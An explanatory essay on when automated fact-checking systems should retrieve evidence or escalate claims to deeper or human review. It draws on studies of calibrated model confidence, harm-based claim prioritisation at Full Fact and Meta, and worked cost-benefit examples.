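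The prompt also affected when the model searched. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to write out its reasoning, spending on searches for the same claims rose from $0.20 to $0.59. Writing out the reasoning apparently made the model more confident, so it judged more claims from memory. FIRE doesn't produce a separate confidence score that an operator could calibrate to correct for this.

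### Training a model to signal doubt

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models to produce a better trigger. In one version, the model states its confidence after answering. If the stated confidence is s, the training reward is 2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. With a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2s − s²) − (1 − p)s² = 2ps − s²,

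which is highest when s = p. The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of being right.

In the other version, the model writes a marker during its reasoning whenever it is uncertain. A right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker earns more on average when p is below about 0.57.

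Guo and colleagues then tested both versions as triggers for retrieval on 500 questions from each of five datasets: HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each system answered without documents, could retrieve once, and then answered again. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Method | Questions with retrieval | Exact match |
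|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 25.9 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 28.4 |
| FLARE | 99.0% | 20.8 |
| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7 |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9 |
| Trained confidence | 48.1% | 41.6 |

FLARE's trigger fired on almost every question, so it did little to separate questions that needed a lookup from those that didn't. The limit of one retrieval may also have hurt the performance of FLARE and DRAGIN, which can search repeatedly while writing an answer.

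The trained models scored far higher with fewer retrievals, but better decisions about when to retrieve cannot explain all of the gain. On Natural Questions, the original model scored 29.2 from memory, while the model with trained confidence retrieved for 25% of the questions and scored 52.4. If training had improved only the decisions about when to retrieve, about 93% of those retrievals would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. That is implausible, because always retrieving lowered the original model's score to 25.4. Training must also have improved the answers themselves, and Guo and colleagues found in separate tests that training raised accuracy without retrieval.

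### Choosing by confidence or at random

Comparing the trigger with random escalation tests it more directly. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) ran this comparison in July 2026 with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 3,000 questions from six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and stated its confidence. If that confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again.

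The scores are F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. The last row shows the result of choosing, in hindsight, the better of searching or not searching for each question.

| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search for random questions | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
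| Search when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

Using the model's stated confidence to choose when to search beat choosing at random in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.024 on average. The confidences were poorly calibrated, but they partly predicted which questions a search would help, with an AUROC of 0.628. That is well below the 0.72 in the running example, though the 0.72 is for predicting mistakes.

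Part of the 0.024 advantage probably doesn't come from choosing which questions to search. GPT-5.5 rarely reported complete certainty, and its threshold was 1.0, so the system searched for 98.5% of its questions. Its results should have been almost the same as with constant searching, but its F1 was about 0.016 higher on average, the same margin as for all three models together. The confidence-guided system used a different prompt and an extra model call, which the random control did not reproduce. A random control with the same prompt and calls would show how much of the advantage comes from the confidence score.

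### The case for always searching

Selective retrieval can miss much of the accuracy gained by retrieving for every question. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on TriviaQA questions. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave "yes" and "no" when judging its own answer. Retrieving for the least confident 25% of questions raised accuracy by 9.09 percentage points, compared with 17.77 when retrieving for every question.

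The score picked out questions where searching helped more than average, since searching a random 25% would have gained only about 4.4 points. Each search raised the chance of a right answer by about 36 points on average among the selected 25%, but it would also have raised it by 11.6 points among the other 75%. Substituting 0.116 for q − p in (q − p)L > c, a search is worthwhile for those remaining questions if a mistake costs more than 8.6 times as much as the search. At the search price FIRE paid in 2024, that threshold is less than one cent. Reading the documents adds to the cost, but few people who check a claim would value a mistake at only a few cents.

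A better confidence score weakens this argument. Xie, Liu and Yao trained the model further, which improved its calibration and raised the AUROC on these questions from 0.83 to 0.91. Retrieving for 57.6% of the questions then gained 18.75 of a possible 19.75 points. Searching on the remaining questions would have added only about 2.4 correct answers per 100 searches, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth about 42 searches. The training also made the threshold more useful. Before it, most confidences were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 30.6%.

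The confidence probe also takes compute. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, selective retrieval fetched 20.4% fewer passages than constant retrieval but used 28.2% more tokens, because every question needed a provisional answer first. A probe can take much less compute, as in the work of Xie, Liu and Yao, which needed only the probabilities for a one-word reply. But at FIRE's prices, one search cost about as much as four GPT-4o-mini verdicts, so a score based on five extra samples would have cost more than the search.

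Always searching has another advantage for fact-checkers, who have to show their evidence. In *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) point out that retrieval links an answer more clearly to the information that supports it. A verdict from a model's memory has no source, however confident the model is, and may rely on an outdated fact.

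Searching often doesn't help, although these arguments assume it does. In tests by Guo and colleagues, retrieving for every TriviaQA question lowered exact match from 54.8 to 43.0. Qwen3-4B started from almost the same accuracy on TriviaQA and gained 17.77 points with retrieval. The models and the documents both differed, so the benefit of a search doesn't depend on the questions alone.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found an even larger contrast between datasets. They tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the same claims with and without retrieved evidence. On AVeriTeC, which pairs real-world claims with web documents, evidence raised accuracy by 21.6 points for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts, evidence lowered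 accuracy by 24.4 and 19.4 points, respectively. The informal posts shared few words with the abstracts, so the search often missed the relevant ones. Some of the apparent harm may come from the dataset, because many ClimateCheck labels can be guessed from the wording of the claims, which inflates accuracy without evidence.

Xie and colleagues also tested a compromise in which FIRE had to search at least once for every claim. On a development set of 631 claims, this cost about 41 cents more. It caught about six more of the 159 false claims but rejected about 14 more of the 472 true ones. They saw no improvement and kept the original rule. An operator who considers accepting a false claim several times worse than rejecting a true one might prefer the required search, although differences this small could be due to chance.

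The quality of the evidence therefore matters more than the resources a search takes. If searches usually find relevant documents, it is better to search once for every claim by default and use the model's confidence to decide whether to search again. If searches often miss relevant documents, searching only when the model is unsure helps keep poor evidence from overturning verdicts the model already got right from memory.

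### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

A low confidence score does not show why a model is unsure. Dey and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge, using two questions about football coaches. Few documents mention the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, so a model may never have learned the name. More reasoning won't supply it, so the system has to search. For Chelsea, a famous club, the training data contains several names, each correct at some time. The model may already know the right name and only need to work out which is the most recent, so Dey and colleagues suggest giving it more time to reason.

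One proposal is to use the model's internal states to estimate missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge separately. Missing knowledge corresponds to how rarely a fact appeared in the training data, and conflict to the entropy of its different versions. Suppose a fact appeared three times, always with the same name. Its entropy is zero, but three appearances may be too few for the model to have learned it, so the system should search. If four names appeared 500 times each, the training data contained plenty of evidence, but the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, so the model should reason further.

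Dey and colleagues have not yet tested this two-part design. Their preliminary experiments used single uncertainty scores to trigger retrieval for Llama-2-7b-chat, an old model, on Natural Questions. With semantic entropy as the trigger, accuracy was 5.9% higher than without retrieval and 3.3% higher than with constant retrieval. The Chelsea example also has a weakness, because reasoning could only choose among former coaches if the club appointed a new one after the training data ended. For a fact that changes over time, a search is safer even when the model has plenty of knowledge.

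Retrieved documents can also conflict. In *Entropic Claim Resolution*, Di Gioia (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop examining them. The system starts with several possible answers and picks the evidence expected to reduce uncertainty, measured as entropy, the most. It settles on an answer once the entropy is low enough, unless the evidence includes both a statement and its negation, in which case it reports the competing answers with their probabilities. In a checking system with a human tier, these conflicts would be good candidates for escalation, since another search may only find more documents on each side.

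### When the evidence makes a wrong answer look certain

After a search, a system with a human tier has to decide whether to accept the new verdict or escalate again. Confidence can be a poor guide here, because the retrieved documents influence it too. In an example from Julka (2026), *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, a model was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search found material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and the model answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples.

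Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and putting the same misleading passage in every prompt tends to cause that kind of mistake. If the model had answered from memory, it might have split its answers between the two pharaohs, and that disagreement would have been a warning. Some systems would make the problem worse. The one built by Xie, Liu and Yao compares the answers from before and after retrieval and keeps the more confident one, so it could replace a low-confidence "Seti I" with a high-confidence "Ramesses II".

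Julka measured how often GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers showed no disagreement across repeated samples, using six sets of questions. All five samples agreed in 59% of the errors with ordinary document search and 42% with a search through a graph of linked facts. Taking more samples did not solve the problem, since on one dataset 68% of the errors with ordinary search still showed no disagreement after 20 samples. The figures include no comparison with answers before retrieval, so they do not show how much certainty the documents added. Some of the errors may come from false information the model had already learned.

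Separately checking whether the retrieved passages support the answer can catch some of these errors. In the Osireion case, the passages contradicted the model's answer. Julka tested a rule that accepts an answer only if the samples agree, the passages support it and the graph connects it to the question. Of the answers that passed, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But only 7.7% passed. At that rate, a system using the rule would send about 92% of claims to the next tier.

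## Escalating the claims that would do most harm

A rule that sends 92% of claims to the next tier is no use when that tier is a small team of people. News Machines, a newsletter for news publishers, reports that Full Fact has 15 full-time journalists, who typically write about 1,000 words per fact check. A team that small has to turn away most of the claims it doubts. Fact-checkers therefore tend to consider first what would happen if a claim were false and people believed it, because they don't think doubt about a trivial claim justifies a day's work.

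The inequality (q − p)L > c gives the same answer. Suppose the 1,000 claims in the running example include a misquotation of a politician, where a mistake would do 100 units of harm, and a false cure, where it would do 10,000. For both claims, p is 0.90, q is 0.98 and c is 50. A deep check would prevent an expected 0.08 × 100 = 8 units of harm for the misquotation and 0.08 × 10,000 = 800 for the cure. Only the second figure exceeds 50, so only the cure goes to a deep check.

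The checker's confidence makes little difference here. Even if the cheap check were no better than a coin toss on the misquotation, a deep check would save only 0.48 × 100 = 48 units, which is less than it costs. The earlier rule of escalating when p < q − c/L still holds, but the threshold now depends on the claim. It is 0.48 for the misquotation and 0.975 for the cure, so the cure is worth a deep check whenever the checker's confidence is below 97.5%.

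### How a desk narrows its intake

Full Fact's software collects text from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media, and splits it into sentences, which Full Fact says number about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A language model labels the type of claim in each sentence, and the software drops types that fact-checkers can rarely use, such as predictions. This leaves tens of thousands of sentences. Harm plays no part at this stage. A prediction may frighten people badly, but nobody can verify it yet, so a deep check would add nothing.

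The software also looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. According to News Machines, it makes 10 million sentence comparisons a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches. A match can lead to a request for a correction.

Each claim also gets a score for checkworthiness, and journalists see the highest-scoring claims under topic headings every morning. A version launched in May 2025 gives higher scores to claims that are specific, measurable and affect many people. It gives lower scores to personal experiences, which nobody else can verify. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) stresses that the team never uses these models to decide whether a claim is true. The ranking therefore contains no estimate of p, unlike the systems in the last two sections, but it has still led to corrections. When someone misreported a study of prostate cancer screening, the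 tool flagged the claim to a fact-checker, who contacted the study's author. The author corrected the report, and a newspaper corrected its coverage.

People make the final choice, which Full Fact says is "not an exact science". Full Fact is more likely to cover a false claim by the Prime Minister on national radio than one by a local councillor on local radio. It also weighs harm to the public, to particular groups and to the democratic process, and cites the misinformation that followed the 2024 stabbings in Southport, in north-west England. Some of its other considerations have little to do with harm, such as whether readers have asked about a claim or will want to read about it.

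Full Fact published just over 643 fact checks in 2025, according to its annual review, or about five every two weekdays. Other organisations use the same software, so many of the third of a million sentences were not meant for Full Fact to check. But even 1% of them would be more than 3,000 a day.

Fact-checkers disagree about whether to check claims that look absurd. An article from RJI, a journalism institute at the University of Missouri, reports that fact-checkers tend to favour claims whose falsity isn't obvious to the average person. Full Fact has nevertheless checked a claim that Tesco was selling carrots grown in Chernobyl, and its *Why we fact check what we fact check* (2024) explains that some people do believe such things. Both positions depend on a guess about what the audience believes, and a journalist who finds a claim ridiculous may be a poor judge of that.

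### What fact-checkers say about their choices

The best evidence on practice outside Full Fact is *Misinformation as a Harm* (Sehat, Li and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries. All 23 said they would prioritize false claims that could cause physical harm, by provoking violence or by leading people into bad health decisions. Many also mentioned harm to society, such as the harm from false claims about elections. Some justified that concern by saying that such claims can lead to physical harm, as when false claims about the 2020 US election preceded the deaths at the Capitol.

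One interviewee, a researcher in South Africa, described what amounts to a formula for L. He considered how many people would act on a claim and how much it would hurt each of them, so a small harm could matter if it reached enough people. If L is the product of the two, a useless remedy that does 1 unit of harm to each of 10,000 people is as bad as a poisonous one that does 100 units to each of 100 people.

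Few of the interviewees had a system for making these estimates. Some teams debated claims in a group chat, while others let each fact-checker choose, with advice from a senior colleague. A Nigerian editor worried that one person's selection could simply reflect that person's biases. Claims that would take too long to check often waited until the easier ones were done, which is sensible when c is high and L is ordinary. Some social media companies paid per completed check, which rewards a desk for picking quick claims whether or not they matter.

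The interviews record what fact-checkers believe they do, and the researchers already suspected that harm was central. They also recruited 12 of the 23 interviewees through personal contacts. Still, the way the interviews were set up can't easily explain why all the interviewees, across 15 countries, agreed about physical harm.

Sehat and colleagues responded with a questionnaire called FABLE, which rates a message on five dimensions: social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. All four fact-checking professionals who reviewed it agreed that it matched their understanding of harm, and one said his organisation already used an unwritten version. Their approval shows that FABLE describes current thinking well, but nobody in that exercise tested whether it leads to better choices.

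The questionnaire measures how severe a harm is and, by design, does not rank one kind of harm above another. Sehat and colleagues point out that people can agree that a faster-spreading claim is more urgent, but may never agree whether a short-term harm outranks a long-term one. The inequality requires a single number for L, so a desk that uses it has to settle that question, at least implicitly.

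### Checkworthiness has several dimensions

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) collects ten dimensions of checkworthiness from earlier research and fact-checkers' accounts. Most of them fit into the inequality. When a desk doesn't check a claim, it in effect accepts the claim as true, so p here is the probability that the claim is true.

| Term | Dimensions of checkworthiness |
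|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake (L) | Harm, spread, urgency, public interest, how readily people will believe the claim |
| Chance that the claim is sound as it stands (p) | How likely the claim is to be false |
| Chance that a deep check gets it right (q) | Whether anyone can check the claim |
| Cost of the deep check (c) | Difficulty, whether someone has already checked the claim |
| No place in the inequality | Amplification |

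Amplification is the risk that a fact check spreads the claim it corrects. If a rumour has reached 200 people and the fact check reaches 20,000, even a correct verdict may do more harm than good. The inequality leaves this out because it assigns no harm to a correct verdict. Several fact-checkers whom Sehat and colleagues interviewed would hold off on a claim with little reach for this reason. Waiting is also risky because much of a viral claim's spread can happen within minutes, and fact-checkers may not be able to see how far a claim has spread on encrypted messaging apps.

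Liu and colleagues built a prototype search tool and tested it with 16 professional fact-checkers. Models scored each claim on four dimensions (verifiable, likely harmful, likely false and of public interest), and the fact-checkers used sliders to adjust how much each dimension counted. They could also describe a new filter in their own words for a language model to apply. The researchers found that fact-checkers implicitly give some dimensions precedence over others.

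A hierarchy can rank claims differently from a weighted score. Suppose a claim scores 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for verifiability. With equal weights its average is 0.5, the same as a claim that scores 0.5 on both. A desk that puts verifiability first would drop the more harmful claim because it could never publish a verdict on it. The inequality also rules out a deep check that cannot raise the chance of a right verdict, because q − p is then zero and no value of L makes the check worthwhile.

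### Cunliffe-Jones's three questions

*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) is the most developed attempt to replace these informal judgements. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a researcher at the University of Westminster, took 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading and compared false claims that had led to harm with similar ones that had not. He defines harm narrowly, as an injury to someone's interests that others can verify objectively, such as illness, violence, a distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief or a passing emotion does not count by itself.

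Fact-checkers using the model need two kinds of evidence before they conclude that a claim could cause a specific harm. Earlier research must show that claims of this type have caused such harm, and the facts about the claim, its audience and its context must show that the conditions for harm exist now. Fact-checkers gather the second kind by answering three questions in order. An example from David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, illustrates the questions. In it, someone tells people who find a lump in their breast to use castor oil instead of seeing a doctor.

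*Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding?* A news report that names the wrong type of aircraft in a crash is inaccurate, but readers still correctly learn that a plane crashed and how many people died. Under the model, such a claim has no potential for specific harm. The castor oil claim would give readers a substantively false understanding, because they would think that the oil can replace a diagnosis.

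*Do enough people believe it to cause the harm?* The number of believers needed depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, but one believer was enough for an attack on the restaurant. A boycott that hurts a large company needs thousands of people to act. For the castor oil claim, one believer is enough. Fact-checkers would look for replies from people who say they have tried the oil or cancelled an appointment. If they find none, they can estimate belief from five features that make claims more credible, including how plausible the claim is, how often people have heard it and whether they trust its source.

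Some claims can do harm even if nobody believes them. A false story can distress a person who has lived through a trauma, and a sensational headline can spread a computer virus to people who click out of curiosity. The model treats these cases separately.

*Can the believers act on it, and do they want to?* Anyone can put off a doctor's appointment, and someone who fears the diagnosis has a motive to, so the castor oil claim could cause harm immediately. Other claims might cause harm only after many repetitions, and the model records those as a separate finding. A false report that a singer has died could pass the first two tests but fail this one, because most people who believed it would have no harmful way to act on it.

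Cunliffe-Jones also cites research to meet the first requirement, a study of people with HIV in Tanzania who took their antiretroviral drugs less reliably while seeking a cure from a healer. The study concerns a different illness and remedy, and users of the model must judge how similar an earlier case has to be.

The order of the questions complicates triage. A fact-checker often can't tell whether a claim is substantively false until someone has done the deep check, and Cunliffe-Jones describes the answer as coming from evidence in the fact check itself. A desk that uses the model to decide what to check has to assume provisionally that the claim is false and go on to the questions about belief and action. That is a reasonable way to estimate L, the harm a mistake would do, but the desk still needs a separate estimate of p.

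### What the trials have shown

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024, including staff from Africa Check, Full Fact, the news agency AFP and the Arab Fact-Checkers Network. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied a six-month trial. They concluded that the process can help direct limited resources to the most urgent claims and that it produces useful data, according to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute. They also called the process a basis for developing a rigorous system, which suggests that they did not think it was rigorous yet.

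Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that false content made with AI is now nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks. In a 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact applied the model on a larger scale, to 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content that had circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It classed 94 of them as substantively false or misleading. Only 46 of the 112 had caused or could cause one of the specific harms in the model, and the other 66 had little or no such potential.

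A desk that used those ratings to choose what to check would have set aside 59% of the items. The sample was not random, so the share could be very different in other collections. But the result shows that the model separates claims that a simple test of falsity would group together, since about half of the 94 substantively false items did not make the list of 46.

No one has yet shown that the 46 were the right ones. Cunliffe-Jones's goals for 2026 include an independent comparison of the model's forecasts with real-world outcomes and a review of whether different users apply the criteria consistently. The comparison will be difficult because many of the predicted effects are broad. Of 58 potential outcomes sorted in the study by the size of the group affected, 39 involved a large part of society or all of it, through effects such as unrest or changes in political attitudes. These have many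 causes, and it is hard to trace a shift in public opinion to one video. Fact-checking also affects the outcomes being measured. If a desk corrects the castor oil claim and nobody is hurt, the forecast may have been wrong or the correction may have worked.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The running example shows how much depends on those forecasts. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are like the false cure, with L at 10,000, and the other 950 are like the misquotation, with L at 100. The first check gets 10% of each group wrong, which makes 5 dangerous mistakes and 95 trivial ones. Harm is unrelated to confidence, so the 200 least confident verdicts include 60% of each kind of mistake, 3 dangerous and 57 trivial. The total loss counts every check and every remaining mistake.

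| Policy | Deep checks | Wrong verdicts left | Total loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 0 | 100 | 60,500 |
| Escalate the 200 least confident verdicts | 200 | 44 | 37,180 |
| Escalate the 50 most harmful claims | 50 | 96 | 23,000 |
| Escalate 50 claims, only 25 of them truly harmful | 50 | 96 | 42,800 |

The last two policies each leave 96 wrong verdicts, of which 3 are dangerous under the last policy and only 1 under the policy in the row above.

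Choosing by harm leaves more than twice as many wrong verdicts as choosing by confidence, but it does much less harm overall because almost all of the remaining mistakes are trivial. Applying the inequality to these claims also leads to this policy. But if the desk recognises only 25 of the 50 dangerous claims and fills the other places with trivial ones, it does worse than if it had chosen by confidence. It has to recognise at least 33 to do better, and nobody knows whether real desks recognise that many.

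### Triage on platforms

Social media companies face the same choice with far more material. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* that it ranks posts for human reviewers by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break its rules. Severity and spread together make up L. The likelihood of a violation replaces 1 − p, though the match isn't exact because a post can be false without breaking a rule.

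Fact-checkers have found Meta's rankings hard to use. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 report on the tool that Meta gave its fact-checking partners. The tool ranked claims using signals such as user reports and popularity, but the fact-checkers could not tell how it combined these signals, so they could not judge whether the rankings matched their own view of which claims were important.

Meta's software also removes some posts without human review. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the software would need much higher confidence before doing so. He estimated that one or two of every ten enforcement actions may have been mistakes. (The same announcement replaced Meta's US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which users write.)

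Let r be the probability that a post breaks the rules, W the harm from removing a post that follows them, and V the harm from leaving up a post that breaks them. Removal is the better choice when rV > (1 − r)W, or r > W/(W + V). The threshold is 0.5 if the two harms are equal and 0.9 if a wrongful removal is nine times as harmful. Raising the threshold makes sense if Meta now gives more weight to wrongful removals, or if it has found that its software was overconfident.

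Severity affects escalation through V. Meta kept scanning for the most severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but decided to act on less severe ones only after a user reported them. Unlike a claim in a cascade, a less severe post that falls short of the new threshold may stay up without human review unless someone reports it.

### The charge of partisan selection

Anyone who chooses claims by harm must decide what counts as harm, and critics suspect that politics influences the decision. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made the best-known academic case against fact-checkers' methods in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They argued that fact-checkers select statements without a scientific procedure and often treat disputed interpretations as matters of fact. They also objected to verdicts on predictions and to single ratings for statements that contain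 several facts.

Replying in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Michelle Amazeen pointed out that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, so their selection was open to their own criticism. She also faulted them for relying on anecdotes, and presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent.

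Her reply defends the verdicts better than the selection of claims. Two organisations can agree on every claim they both check and still choose their claims in a biased way, and they often choose different ones. Uscinski and Butler's criticism is most damaging to tallies that compare the honesty of politicians or parties. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A fact-checking desk checks 50 claims from each, but it follows one party more closely and so spots more of that party's errors. It finds 40 false claims from that party and 20 from the other. Its tally shows that 80% of the first party's checked claims were false and 40% of the second's, although only 10% of each party's claims are false overall.

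Unequal numbers don't prove bias either, because the parties may behave differently. Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org told RJI that his organisation probably wrote more about Democratic advertisements in 2010 because Democrats were making over-the-top claims as they fought to keep the House of Representatives. He may well be right, but the article count is equally consistent with bias.

Written criteria help to some extent. If a desk records why it thought a claim was dangerous, a critic can dispute the reason and check whether the desk applied it to the other side. One of the fact-checkers interviewed by Sehat and colleagues wanted software that let the whole team see and discuss such decisions. Full Fact also considers whether it is checking claims from across the political spectrum. This can mean passing over a more harmful claim for a less harmful one from another party, which a desk might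 accept if readers would otherwise dismiss its verdicts as partisan.

Neither measure makes the tallies reliable. To compare how often two parties are wrong, a desk would have to check a random sample of their claims, and it would then spend much of its time on claims that are true or harmless.

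## Escalating only what a deeper check would settle differently

A deep check may not be worthwhile even for a doubtful and dangerous claim, because it may do no better than the initial check. Some researchers therefore object to ranking claims by confidence or harm alone. They would escalate the claims on which a deep check is likely to correct a wrong verdict.

### Four possible outcomes

The first check and the deeper check can each be right or wrong. The last column below applies this to the 200 escalated claims in the running example, which include 60 of the first checker's mistakes.

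| Cheap verdict | Deep verdict | Effect of escalating | Claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Corrects a mistake | 59 |
| Right | Wrong | Adds a mistake | 3 |
| Right | Right | Spends 50 units for no gain in accuracy | 137 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Spends 50 units for no gain in accuracy | 1 |

The deep checks correct 59 mistakes and introduce 3 new ones, so the total falls by 56, from 100 to 44. The other 138 deep checks leave accuracy unchanged. Changing a verdict doesn't always improve accuracy, because if a claim is true, changing "false" to "partly true" replaces one mistake with another.

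Deeper checks in real systems can do much more harm than the 3 new mistakes in this example. In *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 150 questions about company filings, first from the page that best matched the question and then from the best five pages. Another model graded the answers. By its grading, the extra pages left 110 answers as right or wrong as before, corrected 26 and spoiled 14, which cancelled out more than half the corrections.

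The mix also depends on the model. In *RASER*, Li, Yan and Käfer (2026) tried three kinds of deeper retrieval on questions that require linking several facts. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 53% of answers were right after one search, deeper retrieval clearly improved 14%, and none of the three methods helped another 14%. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 27%, 38% and 27%. The remaining questions showed small or unclear gains. These counts use the best of the three methods for each question, chosen in hindsight, so they leave out any harm from deeper retrieval.

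Even when the first answer is known to be wrong, a costlier attempt often fails too. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) reran failed tasks with one change at a time, such as a stronger model or feedback on errors. In 59.7% of comparisons, none of the changes led to success.

### Two claims and one deep check

Suppose a desk receives two claims. The first is that a minister privately promised a contract to a donor. Both deny it, and there is no public evidence either way, so an initial check that must answer "true" or "false" has a 50% chance of being right, and so does a deep check. The second claim is that a hospital's waiting list has doubled since 2019. The initial check has an 85% chance of being right about this, but a deep check would compare the official figures and be right 99% of the time.

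With L at 1,000 and c at 50, a deep check on the minister claim prevents (0.50 − 0.50) × 1,000 = 0 units of expected harm and wastes 50. On the waiting-list claim it prevents (0.99 − 0.85) × 1,000 = 140 units, for a net gain of 90. Both claims fall below the 0.93 confidence threshold, so a system using it would escalate both. If it could escalate only one, it would choose the minister claim, because confidence in that claim is lower.

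### "Unsettled" as a final verdict

The desk should mark the minister claim "unsettled" and not escalate it. Unlike abstention, this verdict can be right or wrong, because it is a finding that the available evidence does not show whether the claim is true. A checker may have little idea whether the minister made the promise and still be nearly certain that the public record can't settle the question.

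Some automated systems don't allow for this verdict. Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that every answer is unambiguously correct or incorrect. That suits the multiple-choice exams they used, but a fact-checking system built on the same assumption could send the claim about the minister to a human expert who has no more evidence than the model.

Checkers can also use the "unsettled" verdict to excuse a poor search. Suppose a deep check has probability e of finding a record of the minister's conversation, and that its verdict would be right 99% of the time if it found one. The deep check would prevent an expected e × (0.99 − 0.50) × 1,000 = 490e units of harm, which exceeds its cost when e is above about 10%. Before marking a claim "unsettled", the cheap tier therefore has to estimate whether decisive evidence is likely to exist, which its confidence in "true" or "false" does not measure.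 The desk can also note what evidence would settle the claim and reopen it if that evidence appears.

### Why middling claims often gain most

Both tiers usually get very easy claims right, and both may fail on very hard ones. The largest gap between them is often somewhere in the middle, as in these invented figures:

| Difficulty | p | q | Harm prevented (units) | Net gain after paying 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
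| Very easy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −50 |
| Easy | 0.92 | 0.98 | 60 | 10 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.95 | 250 | 200 |
| Hard | 0.55 | 0.65 | 100 | 50 |
| Hopeless | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −50 |

An operator who escalates verdicts from least to most confident starts with the hopeless claims. If deep checks are scarce, they may run out before the operator reaches the middling claims.

The results from Zhu and colleagues fit part of this pattern. Reading more pages lowered accuracy from 36% to 34% on questions about financial metrics, the hardest group. It raised accuracy from 46% to 58% on the middle group and from 58% to 72% on the easiest, so the gain from a deeper check isn't always largest on questions of middling difficulty.

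Zellinger and Thomson give a formula that shows how shared difficulty reduces the value of a confidence score. Let d be the escalation rate, e₁ and e₂ the error rates of the cheap and deep checks on all claims, D the event that the system escalates a claim, and E₁ and E₂ the events that each check gets it wrong. The error rate of the whole cascade is

(1 − d)e₁ + de₂ − Cov(D, E₁) + Cov(D, E₂).

The first two terms give the error rate under random escalation. Each covariance measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. In the running example, random escalation leaves 8.4% of verdicts wrong. Using the confidence score to choose claims escalates 60 of the first checker's mistakes instead of the 20 expected by chance, which lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points to 4.4%. If all 20 mistakes that the deep check would make on the 1,000 claims were among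 the 200 escalated ones, instead of the 4 expected by chance, the error rate would rise by 1.6 points. The cascade would then make 60 mistakes instead of 44, even though the confidence score would be just as good at finding the first checker's mistakes.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* tested this effect with simulated scores that all detected the first model's mistakes equally well (AUROC 0.90). Scores that reflected only whether that model was right beat random escalation by an average of 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points on five benchmarks. When the scores reflected, as far as the simulation allowed, how difficult each question was for the other models too, the results ranged from 2.0 points better than random to 1.8 points worse.

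### Learning to defer

One way to account for the upper tier is to train the escalation rule on that tier's past decisions. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass those patients on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the diagnosis despite its low confidence.

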